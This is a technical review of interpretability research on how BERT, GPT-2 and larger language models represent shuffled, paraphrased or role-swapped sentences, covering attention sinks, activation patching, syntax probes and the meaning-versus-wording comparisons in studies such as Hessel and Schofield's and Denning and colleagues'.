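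[CLS], the marker that opens every BERT input, kept its weight. Brunner and colleagues had also seen that weight vanish, but only in one example. Sun and Marasović note that [CLS] contributed little in an earlier analysis, which multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector. The methods therefore give consistent results for the separator but not for [CLS].

Attention sinks in decoder-only models are usually at the first position. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that almost 80 percent of the attention in Llama 405B went to the start marker on a typical prompt. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens, so a large weight on this token adds little to the output.

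A sink can exaggerate the effect of shuffling. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) measured the attention that tokens in the second half of 40-token texts gave to the first position. The average weight across layers 4 to 11 was 0.563, and it was still 0.561 when they set the first word's embedding to zero. It fell to 0.017 when they replaced the first position embedding with the second one. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on the position, not the word, so shuffling moves its weight from the old first word to the new one and inflates the divergence, as with the Qwen sink described earlier. But if both words have very short value vectors in that position, the output hardly changes.

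The output can also change while most of the attention weight stays on a sink. Suppose a start marker has 90 percent of the weight and a value vector of length 0.1, while the other tokens have value vectors of length 10 that point in roughly the same direction. The marker contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the output, and the other tokens contribute about 0.1 × 10 = 1, so more than 90 percent of the output comes from a tenth of the weight. If an edit moved that tenth to different words, the divergence would stay low, but the output could change almost completely.

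Moving weight to or from a sink can also matter. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so moving attention from the marker to the apostrophe effectively switches the head on. Changing "do not" to "don't" might therefore change the head's output substantially, even though the meaning is the same.

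Attention sinks may make a model more stable. When Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a sentence, the change spread much further through Gemma 7B's representations if they had removed the start marker. They argue that sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens, which also slows the spread of a disturbance. But removing the marker may also give the model unfamiliar input, which could account for part of the difference.

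Researchers still disagree about what sinks do. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the first-position sink to the structure of causal attention and found that it required no meaningful content. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites researchers who have recently argued that the sink carries global information that affects the model's output. Discarding the first token's column without checking its value vectors is therefore risky.

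The size of a head's output is a better guide to its activity than its attention pattern. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. On average, they could set the outputs of more than 12 percent of heads to zero, chosen separately for each input, and keep accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam within 1 percent of the original. The average length of a head's output vectors identified these heads most reliably. Looking only for a strong first-token sink missed more than 7 percent of them. An average of self-attention distance over all heads counts inactive heads as much as active ones.

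### How different heads respond to shuffling

A head may still follow the same rule even when a change in its attention affects the output. To examine this in GPT-2, Chan and colleagues scored its 144 heads for several known functions and compared the scores with the change in attention entropy when they shuffled 30 percent of the text.

The previous-token score is the average attention weight from each token to the one before it in ordinary text. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If "Alan Turing" occurs early in a text and "Alan" occurs again later, the head attends from the second "Alan" to the first "Turing". Chan and colleagues measured this by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and averaging the weight from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its counterpart in the first.

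Entropy changed less in previous-token heads than in induction heads, probably because induction heads need repeated sequences, and shuffling breaks up many of them. Without a clear match, an induction head's attention may spread over more tokens. A previous-token head can work just as well in shuffled text, since every token except the first still has a predecessor. Its attention stays concentrated on that one token, so its entropy hardly changes.

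Shuffling the words gives most of them a new predecessor, so the previous-token head must attend to different words. Its self-attention distance is therefore high even though it follows the same rule as before. Its output still changes, because it now passes on information from a different word.

The correlations are only averages over many heads, and Chan and colleagues found large differences between layers. They don't interpret the correlations as evidence that any type of head causes the model's errors.

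### Putting a clean output back

To test whether a head matters for the model's predictions, Chan and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the perturbed text through GPT-2, replaced one head's output with its output from the clean run, and let the model finish the calculation. They then measured how far this moved the result back toward the clean one:

recovery = (patched − perturbed) / (clean − perturbed) × 100 percent

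For example, replacing 30 percent of the tokens at random raised GPT-2's average negative log-likelihood from 3.92 to 8.57. If patching one head lowered it to 8.10, the recovery would be about 10 percent of the increase.

The strongest pattern involved copying heads, which make the model more likely to output the tokens they attend to. Chan and colleagues identified these heads from the model's weights by passing 5,000 token embeddings through each head's value and output matrices and counting how often the input token was among the five tokens with the highest resulting scores. The table compares the correlations for shuffled text.

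| Head score | Correlation with entropy change | Correlation with recovery of log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −0.670 | −0.011 |
| Induction | 0.609 | −0.017 |
| Copying | 0.248 | 0.603 |

The previous-token and induction scores predicted well how a head's attention would change, but they did not predict whether restoring the head would help. The copying score predicted the recovery from restoring a head much better than it predicted attention change. For random token replacement, its correlation was 0.736 with recovery but only 0.134 with entropy change. A researcher who ranked heads by change in attention entropy to find the most important ones could therefore easily choose the wrong heads.

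These heads may still be important for reasons other than copying. Some heads influence the output more in general, so restoring them would help regardless of their function. Chan and colleagues partly controlled for this by averaging the results for each head and adjusting for its layer and the size of its value and output matrices. The correlation with recovery was still 0.733 for token replacement and 0.505 for shuffling. They conclude that the results don't establish a mechanism specific to copying, because general influence could still explain them. The experiment also covered only the smallest GPT-2 model and one collection of Wikipedia text.

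Patching in a head's clean output also restores more than the attention weights. That output contains information from the original words, which copying heads pass on particularly directly. Patching may therefore help by putting information from missing words back into the model, even if the change in attention did no harm.

### From a description to a cause

Self-attention distance can support a statement such as "this head attends to different words after shuffling". Li and colleagues likewise don't treat their segment-level measure as a causal explanation.

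A word's information can survive a low attention weight, because each token's vector also bypasses the attention step and goes directly into the next calculation. In *Attention-Likelihood Relationship in Transformers*, Ruscio, Maiorca and Silvestri (2023) replaced one word in each of about 20,000 sentences with an unlikely one. In the last layer of RoBERTa-base, the word's average attention weight on itself fell from 0.124 to 0.043. They suggest that the model handles unexpected words by canceling their information and relying on the context, but the weights alone don't establish this. The drop was also not consistent across layers, as the word's weight on itself rose slightly in the three layers before the last.

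A direct test would change only the attention weights. The researcher would run the perturbed sentence, keep its value vectors, and substitute the attention weights from the clean run in one head. If this restored the original answer, the change in weights would be at least part of the cause. The reverse test puts the perturbed weights into the clean run to see whether they are enough to cause the error. Both tests are more specific than replacing a head's whole output, or the hidden state at some position, as Hu and colleagues did.

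These tests are simplest when a one-token synonym replaces a word, because every token stays in place. If the text is shuffled, a researcher testing an encoder must first rearrange the clean attention matrix to match the new word order. In a decoder-only model, the rearranged matrix would put weight on later tokens, which the causal mask blocks. Removing those weights and rescaling the rest would change the attention pattern again, so the test would no longer restore the clean weights.

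## What do the scores show when word order is disturbed?

Hessel and Schofield (2021) reported that shuffling the words of a sentence leaves much of BERT's internal state recognizable, although later layers change more than early ones. Whether this counts as robustness is still disputed. A model may tolerate shuffling because it can still recover the meaning, or because it makes little use of syntax, the rules that combine words into phrases and sentences.

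### Shuffling whole sentences

Hessel and Schofield took 100 sentences from the training data of each of eight tasks in GLUE, a collection of tests of English language understanding. They ran the 800 sentences and 32 shuffled versions of each through the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Both models had learned from ordinary text, with no special training on shuffled sentences.

In both models, token identifiability fell with depth and self-attention distance rose. Neither score came close to its chance level of 1, even in the last layers. The distances for individual heads ranged from roughly 0 to 0.7.

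Identifiability could fall in later layers even if the vectors move no further there, because the vectors of different words may get closer together as each takes in more of the sentence. The rise in self-attention distance is separate evidence that later layers respond more to word order, although part of the rise may come from earlier layers.

### Fine-tuning on shuffled text

The two scores don't measure whether a model can still do anything useful with shuffled words. Hessel and Schofield tested this by fine-tuning BERT (training it further on particular tasks) with the words shuffled in both the training and the test sentences. The last column of the table gives the results of a much simpler model that ignores word order because it averages fixed word vectors.

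| Task | What the model must decide | BERT, original order | BERT, shuffled | Averaged word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Does one sentence imply another? | 84.2 | 79.8 | 56.0 |
| QNLI | Does a sentence answer a question? | 90.6 | 86.2 | 72.1 |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 89.1 | 87.5 | 79.1 |
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | 92.6 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| RTE | Does one text imply another? | 68.4 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
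| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 50.7 | 14.3 | 0.0 |

The CoLA score is a correlation between the model's judgments and the correct ones, multiplied by 100, so 0 is chance level. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

Shuffling the words lowered BERT's score by only 4.4 points on MNLI and QNLI and 1.6 on QQP. On MNLI, BERT still led the averaging model by 23.8 points, down from 28.2 with the words in order. RoBERTa lost more on some tasks, including 10.3 points on SST-2 and 11.1 on RTE. Some of these losses may not be due to word order, because Hessel and Schofield also removed capitalization and punctuation from the shuffled text.

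These results are better evidence about the tasks than about BERT's robustness. BERT had trained on shuffled text, so it could learn to rely on clues that don't depend on word order. In QNLI, for example, "when did the war end" and "the war ended in 1918" share enough words to suggest a match in any order.

CoLA is different because the correct label describes the original sentence. The model has to guess from the shuffled words whether their original order was grammatical. Shuffling destroyed most of the information needed to do this, so the model's low score does not show a lack of robustness.

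Hessel and Schofield also used diagnostic sentences that test specific aspects of language, again scored by correlation. Shuffling lowered BERT's score from 31.7 to −4.3 on double negation, from 61.8 to 46.1 on quantifiers such as "all" and "some", and from 8.0 to −8.6 on temporal relations such as "before". But on predicate-argument structure, which includes who did what to whom, the score only fell from 39.2 to 39.1. Word order is often the only clue to these roles in English, so a model that used it well should have scored higher with the words in order. The result therefore looks more like neglect of syntax than robustness.

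Shuffling lowers scores more on other tasks. Hessel and Schofield cite an earlier experiment with DREAM, a test of dialogue comprehension, in which shuffling the passages and questions lowered BERT's accuracy from 63 to 41 percent. Always giving the same answer would have scored 33 percent.

Insensitivity to word order can also be useful, such as when copyright or privacy rules prevent an archive from releasing full texts but allow it to release word counts. BERT detected offensive content in social media posts almost as well from shuffled words (83.4) as from the original text (84.1), on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. On medical transcripts, shuffling raised its accuracy from 30.1 to 34.3 percent. One possible reason is that these transcripts average 578 tokens and BERT can process only 512 at a time. Cutting a long transcript to fit removes its ending, but if the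 words are shuffled first, the cut removes words from throughout the text.

### Pre-training on shuffled text

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words within each sentence used for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text by filling in missing words. Their models still did well on many tasks after fine-tuning. They concluded that pre-training succeeds almost entirely because models learn which words tend to occur together, not because they learn syntax.

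Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that models trained on shuffled words still contained information about word order. They gave the models ordinary sentences and trained a simple classifier to tell from the final vectors of two words which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80.4 percent of the time for a normally trained RoBERTa and 71.8 percent for one trained on shuffled words. For a model without position embeddings, it was right 50.2 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

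This is surprising, because the shuffled model's training text hardly ever had words in their natural order. Abdou and colleagues traced part of the effect to how Sinha and colleagues had shuffled the text. They had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a rare word always stayed together in the right order. If "cygnet" splits into "cy", "gn" and "et", those three pieces would appear in sequence wherever the word landed, and from many such sequences the model could learn to use neighboring positions. Short sentences also keep some original word pairs by chance. Even shuffling after the split leaves a weak clue, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

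The classifier shows that the model encodes the positions of words in its input. This is a weaker ability than distinguishing grammatical orders from ungrammatical ones, or identifying how word order affects meaning.

Abdou and colleagues also tested the models on tasks that depend more on word order than most GLUE tasks do. In one type, the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Word order shows that Sid did the explaining, which makes him the likely referent of "he". On WinoGrande, a large set of such problems, the normal model got 62.9 percent right and the shuffled model 55.7 percent (guessing scores about 50 percent). On ReCoRD, a reading comprehension test, the score fell from 73.5 to 61.1. On two other tests, COPA and MultiRC, the average loss was only 1.75 points.

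WinoGrande and ReCoRD were filtered to remove examples that a model could solve through simple word associations, which may be why word order mattered more there. The small losses on GLUE are therefore partly due to what GLUE tests. This doesn't contradict Hessel and Schofield's scores, which come from models with ordinary pre-training.

### Which changes in order matter most?

A full shuffle breaks up every phrase, so it can't show what kind of order a model depends on. Alleman and colleagues rearranged sentences more selectively and measured the distortion in each layer of BERT. Distortion is the typical change in a vector entry, in standard deviations. They took the sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with annotated phrase structure.

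In one experiment, sentences were cut into chunks of one to seven words and the chunks were shuffled. With two-word chunks, "the dog bit the man in the park" could become "man in the dog the park bit the". Shuffling small chunks distorted the vectors from the early layers onward, while shuffling large chunks had little effect until the later layers. Early layers therefore seem to depend mostly on a word's immediate neighbors, and later layers on longer stretches of text.

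Another experiment compared swapping two phrases with a control swap of two spans that cut across phrase boundaries. In "the dog bit the man in the park", swapping "the dog" with "the man" gives "the man bit the dog in the park", while a control swap of "dog bit" with "in the" gives "the in the the man dog bit park". BERT's vectors changed less when the phrases stayed whole, even for words that had not moved. The control spans were as long as the phrases, so the difference does not come from moving more words.

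Lower distortion is not necessarily better. The phrase swap in this example reverses who bit whom, while the control swap produces nonsense. A user who wants a model to be sensitive to changes in meaning would want it to respond to both swaps.

Alleman and colleagues also swapped pairs of neighboring words and counted how many phrase boundaries each swap crossed:

| Swapped words | Result | Boundaries crossed |
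|---|---|---|
| the, dog | dog the bit the man | 0 |
| bit, the | the dog the bit man | 1 |
| dog, bit | the bit dog the man | 2 |

Distortion increased with the number of boundaries, and the differences grew with depth. In the last layer, a swap within a phrase caused 0.042 less distortion than a swap across a boundary. Words in the same phrase tend to occur together more often, which could explain the difference without syntax, but controlling for this only reduced it to 0.031. The effect is reliable but small on a scale where 1.41 corresponds to redrawing the representation at random. In the first layer, the difference was about 0.001, and with the control it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

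Untrained models with random weights showed the same distortion in every layer and for every type of swap, so the sensitivity to phrases must come from training and not from the architecture alone. The results for neighboring words were similar in RoBERTa and three other models related to BERT.

To check whether distortion is related to a loss of grammatical information, Alleman and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the vectors of intact sentences and applied them to the swapped ones. Distortion was only weakly related to the probes' errors about parts of speech, but much more consistently related to their errors about how far apart two words are in the sentence's phrase structure. This supports using distortion as a measure of syntactic change, at least for swaps of neighboring words.

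Changes in attention explain part of the distortion. Attention weights changed little in early layers and progressively more in later ones, and usually changed more when a swap crossed more boundaries. When Alleman and colleagues controlled for the attention change, the correlation between distortion and phrase structure became much weaker but did not disappear. They suggest that the rest comes from distortion in earlier layers. This statistical analysis does not prove that the attention changes caused the distortion, because a disturbance from an earlier layer can alter both the attention weights and the value vectors.

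### Phrases and clauses in three languages

English relies heavily on word order, but many languages mark the roles of words with endings and allow freer arrangements. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) classes English and Chinese as strict and Hungarian, Japanese and Latin as more flexible. The same rearrangement is more likely to preserve the meaning in a flexible language, so a model might reasonably respond less to it.

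Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021), in *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, compared English, Swedish and Russian, which has the freest word order of the three. They built three datasets per language, each with 10,000 pairs of original and rearranged sentences:

- Phrase shifts reorder words within a phrase, so that "go to school" becomes "go school to".
- Clause shifts move whole parts of a sentence, for example by putting a "that" clause at the front.
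- Full shuffles put all the words in random order.

Taktasheva and colleagues tested M-BERT, a version of BERT trained on 104 languages, and the encoder of M-BART, a model trained on 25 languages. They expected M-BART to be more robust because its training included restoring text in which the sentences were out of order.

One method treats an attention matrix as a network of links between words and extracts a tree from the strongest links. The researchers compared this tree with the sentence's correct grammatical tree and calculated the share of links that matched. This share changed little under phrase and clause shifts but a lot under full shuffles. A second, similar method, based on how much each word affects the model's prediction of another, showed the same pattern. With this method, M-BART's trees generally changed less than M-BERT's, as expected.

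The extracted trees were not very accurate to begin with. In the summary tables, the attention method recovered 20 to 42 percent of the links, with only about 20 percent in the clause-shift data. Because these scores had little room to fall, a small drop is weak evidence that the model preserves syntax.

Taktasheva and colleagues also calculated the probability the models assigned to each sentence. Sentences stayed comparatively probable after phrase shifts but became much less probable after clause shifts and full shuffles. The models therefore responded to clause shifts, even though the extracted trees hardly changed.

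More attention heads were insensitive to the changes in Russian than in the other languages. Flexible word order may be one reason, but Russian also has more word endings, which provide the same information in any order. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) can separate these two explanations because it scrambles sentences in five languages and also replaces words with their dictionary forms, which removes the endings. Its models, M-BERT and XLM-R, are again multilingual encoders.

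### A puzzling result for full shuffles

Taktasheva and colleagues also measured token identifiability, but their description of the results is hard to reconcile with their other findings. They write that identifiability falls toward the output layer for phrase and clause shifts, apart from some sharp rises, but is high for full shuffles. High identifiability would mean that the models are very stable under the most destructive edit, whereas the extracted trees and sentence probabilities suggest that they are very sensitive to it. In their discussion, Taktasheva and colleagues also count the representation scores as evidence of sensitivity to major changes.

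Their appendix doesn't resolve the contradiction. It plots token identifiability for phrase and clause shifts in Russian, but not for full shuffles.

Sentence length does not explain this result. The maximum score rises with length, and sentences in the full-shuffle data average 10 to 11 tokens, compared with 11 to 13 for phrase shifts and 19 to 20 for clause shifts. Length alone would therefore give full shuffles the lowest maximum.

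Both findings may instead be correct, because they concern different properties. After a full shuffle, the vector for "dog" may still be easy to match with the original "dog", even if the model no longer links it to the right verb. Hessel and Schofield's results for BERT fit this explanation. However, it doesn't explain why identifiability would be higher for full shuffles than for phrase shifts, which leave most words next to their old neighbors.

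The simplest explanation may be a wording error, with "high" referring to sensitivity instead of the score. This is only a guess, though it would agree with the discussion. Applying all three edits to the same sentences and reporting the plain share of correct matches would settle the question.

### What happens without position embeddings?

Taktasheva and colleagues also replaced the models' position embeddings with zeros or random numbers. Self-attention distance fell considerably in both cases. They take this as evidence that the models make only marginal use of position to work out syntax.

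The result with zeros does not support this conclusion. The distance is always 0 in an encoder without position embeddings, so it would fall just as far in a model whose syntax depended entirely on position. If anything, the fall shows that position information caused the changes in attention.

In their appendix, Taktasheva and colleagues compare trained and zeroed position embeddings for full shuffles in Swedish. Any distance above 0 that remains with zeroed embeddings must have another cause, possibly capital letters. In their examples, the rearranged sentence starts with a capital letter, so "wanted" becomes "Wanted" when it moves to the front. Their version of M-BERT is case-sensitive, so the two sentences don't contain exactly the same tokens.

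A low distance is unsurprising with random position embeddings, although they don't force it to be 0. The attention heads learned to respond to particular position vectors and may respond only weakly to random ones.

The comparison of extracted trees has a similar problem. If the attention weights between words are the same before and after shuffling, the method extracts the same tree from both sentences, apart from ties between repeated words. The difference in accuracy is then 0 whether the trees are good or bad. Comparing the trees of intact sentences with and without the trained position embeddings would be more informative.

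Taktasheva and colleagues report that zeroed and random embeddings only slightly affected the tree results for English. If this finding includes full shuffles, which changed the trees a lot when the embeddings were trained, it conflicts with the mathematics. The scoring may have failed to match every shuffled word with its correct place in the original tree, which would explain the conflict.

### Syntax probes can fail when similarity is high

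A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a representation still contains usable information about syntax. La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, tested this with word substitutions instead of reordering. They replaced up to three words per sentence with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and chose the substitutions that changed the grammatical structure least. Then they applied probes trained to extract syntax from the vectors of intact sentences.

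When up to two words were replaced, the average cosine similarity between the original and edited sentences was 0.98 in RoBERTa's last layer and 0.90 in BERT's. But the probes' accuracy at finding the root of the sentence, usually the main verb, fell by 53 percentage points for RoBERTa and 50 for BERT. The share of grammatical links they recovered fell by 18 points for RoBERTa and 16 for BERT.

These are close to worst-case results, because La Malfa and colleagues generated several edits of each sentence and kept the most damaging one. The synonyms don't always preserve the meaning. In one example, a "windpipe cell" becomes a "trachea cubicle".

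The probes may also be more fragile than the representations. La Malfa and colleagues tested GloVe and Word2Vec, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector. Replacing one word leaves all the other vectors unchanged, yet accuracy at finding the root fell by 44 and 53 points. The probes were neural networks with around 10 million parameters, so they may have learned patterns that don't carry over to unusual word combinations.

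The size of the accuracy loss also depends on the measure used. For BERT's last layer, the rank correlation between the predicted and true grammatical distances fell by only 0.003, but La Malfa and colleagues argue that this correlation does not reliably show whether two grammatical trees are similar. Their experiment therefore shows that a particular probe can lose much of its accuracy while cosine similarity remains high, but not that the vectors have lost the syntactic information.

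### Word order in newer and larger models

The scores from BERT, RoBERTa and M-BART, encoders that date from 2018 to 2020, are now mostly of historical interest. Researchers have since studied similar questions in larger, decoder-only models, but usually with other measures.

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 models, from encoders and GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. For each model, they averaged the token vectors of each sentence and calculated the distance between every pair of sentences. The correlation between two models' distances shows whether the same sentences are similar in both.

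The average correlation was 0.47 when both models processed the original sentences. It fell slightly to 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, and to 0.22 when that model received the original words in scrambled order. A shuffled list of only the content words gave a similar correlation of 0.21. At this level, word order matters much more than word choice.

In the first layer, scrambled sentences produced almost as much agreement between models as intact ones, and more than paraphrases did. The effect of scrambling grew through the middle layers, which resembles the pattern in BERT. But the small effect in the first layer is partly due to the averaging. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a scrambled sentence with the same tokens as the original has the same average vector before the first layer. A paraphrase contains different words, so its average vector differs from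 the start. Wu and Khosla's scores measure agreement between models, not the stability of one model's token representations.

Self-attention distance is hard to interpret in decoder-only models because shuffling changes which words each token can attend to. *Transformer as an Euler Discretization of Score-based Variational Flow* (2026) largely avoids this problem by shuffling only the first part of a text, between 20 and 95 percent of the tokens, and examining the tokens after it. Each of these later tokens can still attend to the same words as before, but in a different order. The experiment uses 1,945 Wikipedia texts and three Qwen and Llama models with between 0.5 billion and about 1 billion parameters.

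*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the intrinsic dimension of ordered and shuffled prompts. The curves of intrinsic dimension across layers were qualitatively similar in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, and three other estimation methods gave consistent results.

In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested the largest models in these experiments, with 32, 120 and 671 billion parameters. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Chen and colleagues had each model write such a chain, shuffled it, and had the same model answer from the shuffled version. They forced it to answer immediately, because otherwise it could solve the problem again from scratch. Without any chain, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46 percent of the mathematics problems when it could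 write freely, but none when it had to answer immediately.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on competition mathematics (AIME 2025), programming problems (CodeElo) and multiple-choice science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

| Task | Model | Original chain | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled | Tokens shuffled | No chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
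| Mathematics | GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 | 90.9 | 62.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| Programming | OLMo-3.1-32B | 55.9 | 46.3 | 0.3 | 12.8 | 7.6 |
| Programming | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 27.5 | 21.8 |
| Programming | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.5 | 61.0 | 27.2 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| Science | OLMo-3.1-32B | 58.1 | 55.6 | 48.0 | 26.8 | 35.9 |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 71.2 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
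| Science | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 47.0 |

For two of the three models, the mathematics scores support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the order of a reasoning chain hardly matters for extracting the answer, as long as the words stay whole. The programming scores support it much less, because the order of a program's instructions is part of the answer. Shuffling only the lines lowered OLMo's programming score by 9.6 points, and shuffling the words left it with almost no correct programs.

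Some of the accuracy on mathematics problems comes from looking up the answer, a single number that often appears several times in the chain. When Chen and colleagues masked every occurrence of the correct answer, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 91.3 percent to 73.3 percent with the lines in order and 71.3 percent with the lines shuffled. The model could therefore often reconstruct the answer from the remaining steps, even out of order. Chen and colleagues don't report this test with shuffled words, so it is unclear how much of the success in that condition comes from finding the answer in the text.

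Inserting a false answer three times as often as the true one did not lower GPT-OSS's accuracy, whether the words of the chain were in order or shuffled, so the model doesn't simply pick the most frequent candidate. But the false answer was always 123, which may have been easy to rule out for many problems.

In mathematics, shuffling tokens did far more damage than shuffling words, because it also breaks up words and numbers. The order of the pieces within a word matters here, as it did in Abdou and colleagues' analysis of pre-training.

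OLMo's tolerance of shuffled words in mathematics seems to come from pre-training. A version without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, scored 78.3 percent on shuffled words, almost the same as the tuned model. But in programming, instruction tuning made the model less tolerant of shuffling. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the words within each line, the untuned version solved 35.0 percent of the problems and the tuned version solved 3.9 percent.

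A model that can use scrambled text can't necessarily restore the original order. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, asked 12 language models to unscramble fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Each expression has only one correct order, so a random guess would be right about 4 percent of the time. Without examples in the prompt, even leading models often restored fewer than 35 percent of the expressions.

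## Can the scores tell a change of meaning from a change of wording?

Most stability scores can't reliably distinguish a change of meaning from a change of wording. In four language models, a sentence that reverses who did what to whom scores as closer to the original than a passive version with the same meaning. Some attention heads do track meaning, but averaging over the whole model hides their effect.

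Hessel and Schofield's experiments could not settle this question because all their edits reorder the same words. Shuffles that move more words usually damage the meaning more, so either the reordering or the damage to meaning could cause a rise in self-attention distance. The scores also average over every kind of shuffle. "The dog bit the man" has 60 distinct word orders. One is "the man bit the dog", a normal sentence with a different meaning, and most of the others are nonsense.

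### A two-by-two test

The size of an edit and its effect on meaning can vary independently. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as texts that have the same meaning but may differ in words and structure. He gives the example of "avoid procrastination" and "stop postponing what you seek to do", which share no words. In another example, deleting "not" from "do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the meaning.

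A fair test would therefore cross small and large edits with preserved and changed meaning. Here are four edits of "the dog bit the man":

| | Meaning preserved | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit | the dog once bit the man | the dog never bit the man (negation) |
| Large edit | the hound sank its teeth into the guy (full paraphrase) | the guy sank his teeth into the hound (role swap) |

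Both small edits insert one word in the same place. "Once" adds almost nothing to the meaning, while "never" negates it. Both large edits replace three words and add three more, and they use almost the same vocabulary.

A distance that tracks meaning would be low in the left column and high in the right one. A distance that tracks the size of the edit would be low in the top row and high in the bottom one. Suppose a model gives these distances (the numbers are invented):

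| | Meaning preserved | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Large edit | 0.40 | 0.45 |

In each row, the edit that changes the meaning has the higher distance. But the negation moves the model's state much less than the paraphrase does, so no single cutoff separates the two columns.

We can score this as a classification task. We pair every meaning-changing edit with every surface edit and compute the share of pairs in which the meaning-changing edit has the higher distance, counting ties as half. This share is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. In the example, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A score that measured only edit size would get 0.5, because it would tie on the pair in each row and get one of the other two pairs right and one wrong.

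The AUC is only informative if all four cells contain enough examples. If every surface edit were a typo and every meaning-changing edit a full shuffle, a score that measured only edit size could reach an AUC of 1. If every surface edit were a full paraphrase and every meaning-changing edit a negation, the same score's AUC could fall to 0. It is therefore best to report the AUC for each row separately, and for the hardest comparison, between small edits that change the meaning and large edits that change only the wording.

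Matching two edits by the number of words they change is a good start, but the edits should also add the same number of tokens, be about equally plausible and, in a decoder-only model, fall at similar positions. Plausibility matters because "the man bit the dog" describes a less likely event than "the dog bit the man", so a model might respond to the surprise rather than the change of roles. A researcher can avoid this by choosing events that are equally likely both ways, or by keeping only pairs of edits to which the model assigns similar probabilities. It also helps to compute the AUC for the raw number of changed words as a baseline, since an internal score that does no better adds nothing to the count.

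The labels also need care, because whether two sentences mean the same thing is partly a matter of degree and context. In one of Wahle's examples, "my chihuahua is sick" and "my dog is sick" are roughly equivalent when they refer to the same animal. But the same word swap would change the meaning of a sentence about disliking chihuahuas, since someone who dislikes them may like other dogs. People should therefore judge the edited sentences, and the test should leave out pairs they disagree on.

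None of the studies below applies token identifiability or self-attention distance to edits of this kind. They mostly compare vectors by angle, and each covers only part of the table.

### Role swaps and passives

Denning and colleagues came closest to the full test. They wrote 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author", made four versions of each, and measured the cosine similarity between each version and the original. The versions came out in the same order in all four models (BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon):

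| Similarity to the original | Version | Same roles? | Same grammar? | Same nouns and verb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | The author saved the lawyer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second | The author was saved by the lawyer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third | The attorney rescued the writer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lowest | The attorney was rescued by the writer | No | No | No |

In the last layer, shared words seem to have mattered most, followed by grammar. The role swap, which changes who saved whom, was closest to the original in that layer and closer than the passive across layers.

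People's judgments of the same sentences were very different from the scores. In an online experiment, 117 participants rated the passive version about as similar to the original as the synonym version, and much more similar than the role swap. They rated the role swap no more similar to the original than the version that changed everything.

In the two-by-two test, a rule that labels the more distant version as the change of meaning would usually be wrong. Denning and colleagues estimated that the role swap would be closer to the original than the passive would be for 77 to 91 percent of such sentences in Llama 2, and for 95 to 100 percent in BERT.

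Edit size may explain part of this result. Both edits swap the same two nouns, but the passive also adds "was" and "by".

A second experiment controlled for this better. Denning and colleagues used sentences like "the man gave the woman the milk" in 12 grammatical forms, such as "it was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Each form also had a version in which the woman gave the milk to the man, making 24 sentences per set. With 50 sets, they could compare pairs of sentences with the same roles to pairs with opposite roles that differed in the same number of grammatical features.

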